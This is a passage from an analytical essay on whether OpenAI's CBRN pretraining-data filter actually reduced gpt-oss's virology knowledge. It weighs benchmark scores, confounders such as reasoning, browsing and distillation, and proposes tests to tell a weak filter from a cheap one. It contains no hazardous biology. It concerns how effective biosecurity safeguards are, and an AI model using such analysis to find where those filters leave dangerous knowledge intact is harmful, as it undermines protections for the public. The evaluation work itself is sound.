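Results from outside OpenAI are of limited help. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well models troubleshoot complex virology experiments. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. eWeek reported scores of 43.8% for o3, 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for o4-mini, but its report appeared before gpt-oss and has no score for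 it.

Those figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's own virology results. OpenAI used an older, 350-question version of the test with a human average of 40%, not 22.1%, so a score of 41% does not mean the same thing on both. SecureBio later ran the newer test on gpt-oss, but used only the 101 questions that don't require images, because the model can't process images. With 101 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is about 13 points.

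METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss's risks. It did not measure the model's overall capabilities, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Because of the review, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and ran all the models again.

### A low cost, or a weak filter

If the filter worked as intended, these results are encouraging for filtering. A model trained with perhaps 130 times the compute of the *Deep Ignorance* models performed about as well as its competitors in biology, as we would expect if larger models absorb the cost of filtering.

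The most direct support comes from comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data was not downsampled in the same way. The two models do about equally well on general tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After adjusting for differences in refusal rates, they found that gpt-oss was "not off trend" and concluded that halving the biology data had no substantial effect.

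This is useful evidence about how much biology text a large model needs. It agrees with the experiment by Roland and colleagues in which a model trained without half its specialist text still learned most of the subject. But it concerns downsampling, not the CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data also went through that filter. If it did, the filter would have damaged both models, and comparing them would not reveal it.

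Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was more sceptical when the models came out. He saw no substantial drop on any biology task, including those where he hoped to see one. He argued that a developer serious about filtering would remove virology text in a way that greatly lowered scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. He guessed that the filter had done very little, though he put the chance of a large effect at about 40%. If he is right, we cannot use the models' small loss of capability to estimate the loss from a filter that works.

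The three experiments at several model sizes support his argument, since removing a subject hurt performance on that subject more as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues also found that their protein models needed data from a family of viruses to predict it well, and did not readily transfer what they had learned from other families. If language models behave similarly, a filter that removed most virology text should have left a model the size of gpt-oss-120b noticeably weak in virology. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

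High scores on troubleshooting tests do not prove that the filter failed. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and many of the questions depend on general laboratory skills that a biothreat filter is not meant to remove. The filter may have accurately removed a small amount of dangerous material and left the rest of virology alone. In that case, the model would have lost little capability because so little data was removed, and a developer could not use the result to predict how much capability a wider filter would remove.

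A rough calculation shows how little the scores should change a developer's mind. Suppose that before seeing them, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the filter was strong, meaning that it removed most of the virology text, and, independently, a 50% chance that a strong filter would reduce capabilities only slightly at this scale. The chances of seeing undamaged virology scores in each case are invented.

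| Filter used on gpt-oss | Would a strong filter be cheap? | Chance before seeing the scores | Chance of undamaged scores | Chance after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | 25% | 95% | 42% |
| Weak | No | 25% | 95% | 42% |
| Strong | Yes | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Strong | No | 25% | 5% | 2% |

The developer's confidence that a strong filter would reduce capabilities only slightly rises from 50% to just 56%, because the most likely explanation for the scores is now that the filter was weak. If OpenAI had shown that its filter was strong, the same scores would have raised that confidence to 86%. The details OpenAI left out about its filter would therefore be more useful here than another set of test scores.

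### Other explanations for the scores

Even the damage from a strong filter could be hard to see in these results, because gpt-oss differs from the comparison models in many other ways.

Later training taught the gpt-oss models to reason at length, using problems in science, mathematics and programming. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.1% at its highest, a gain of 13 points with the same stored knowledge. A model that reasons well can rule out wrong options or work out a fact it does not remember, so reasoning could hide a loss of several points from filtering.

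GPT-4o had the same CBRN filters as gpt-oss but scored only 32.0% on HealthBench, compared with 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Because both models were filtered, something other than the presence of a filter must have caused the gap of more than 25 points.

In at least some of OpenAI's biology tests, the gpt-oss models could search the web while the other open models had to answer from memory. OpenAI blocked certain sites to prevent cheating, but a model could still look up ordinary virology that a filter had removed from its training data. Those scores reflect how useful the model is with a search tool much more than what it learned in pretraining. The comparison without browsing avoids this problem.

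OpenAI does not say whether it trained gpt-oss on answers written by stronger models such as o3. Developers often train models this way, and it could restore some boundary knowledge if the stronger model had learned from unfiltered text. Some early users also had the impression that gpt-oss did much better on standard tests than on unfamiliar questions. If that is true, its scores may overstate how much biology it knows.

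The gpt-oss models recall relatively few facts of any kind. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly without browsing, gpt-oss-20b 6.7% and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI says this is expected because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the same reason for o4-mini doing worse than o3 on questions about people. Matching o4-mini is therefore not a demanding test of specialist recall.

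The floor effect that limits the 2025 experiments may therefore affect these results too. How far it applies to gpt-oss-120b depends on whether specialist knowledge grows with total or active parameters. If a topic with 1,000 works loses three quarters of its text, the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references predicts a loss of 5.7 points based on the model's 117 billion total parameters, but only 1.4 points based on its 5.1 billion active parameters. The experiments on rare facts mostly used models in which every parameter is active, so they do not show which prediction is more accurate.

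Ideally, gpt-oss would be compared with a model known to have trained on all the hazardous and borderline text that gpt-oss missed, but none of the comparison models is known to have done so. OpenAI may also have applied its CBRN filters to the training data for o3 and o4-mini, and the developers of the open models may have removed some of the same papers for reasons such as copyright or poor text quality.

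Reasoning and browsing could hide damage from the filter, while a small number of active parameters could cause a weakness in virology that looks like such damage. Published scores offer no obvious way to correct for all of these problems.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Anyone can download gpt-oss, so outsiders could learn more about the filter without OpenAI's help. They would need to test the model's knowledge of the forget domain, using a proxy such as WMDP-Bio, separately from its knowledge of harmless virology. The tests should measure what the model recalls from memory as much as possible, with browsing turned off and reasoning kept short.

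| Knowledge of the forget domain | Knowledge of harmless virology | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower than expected | About as expected | The filter worked at low cost |
| Much lower than expected | Much lower than expected | The filter worked but was costly |
| About as expected | About as expected | The filter was weak or very narrow |
| About as expected | Much lower than expected | The filter was inaccurate, or something else caused the loss |

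It is hard to know how well gpt-oss-120b would do in virology without the filter. One approach is to compare virology with equally specialised subjects that are far from any CBRN filter, such as geology. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b gets about 72% as many answers right as o4-mini. If it got 72% as many right in geology but only 30% as many in virology, the filter would be the likely cause. If the figure were 72% in both, the filter probably did not reduce its virology knowledge, unless o4-mini had the same gap in virology.

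Such a test could use 1,000 questions. Suppose that o4-mini answers 40% of the virology questions correctly. A model with the usual shortfall would answer 29%, and one with the larger shortfall would answer 12%. The margin of error on the gap between o4-mini and the other model would be about 4 points, which is small enough to easily distinguish an 11-point gap from a 28-point one.

The two gpt-oss models can also be compared with each other, without an outside model. gpt-oss-120b has nearly six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI describes the same data filtering for both. If the larger model's advantage is as big in virology as in geology, the filter probably removed little virology. A much smaller advantage in virology would suggest that the filter worked, since on viral mutations the protein models trained without viral data got only about 36% of the usual improvement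 from scale. This comparison avoids differences between developers, but it includes only two model sizes, and the subjects would have to be equally hard.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the share of documents its filter removed from virology, immunology and a few other fields. That would not reveal hazardous content or require new training. The good scores would be impressive if the filter removed 60% of virology papers, but unsurprising if it removed 0.1%.

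The best evidence would still be a matched pair, which would not be very expensive at this scale. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, training an unfiltered twin of gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of Grok 4. A twin of gpt-oss-20b would cost a little over $400,000 and still use about 13 times as much compute as a *Deep Ignorance* run. OpenAI would need to release only the twin's scores on harmless biology and its loss on ordinary virology papers, not the model itself.
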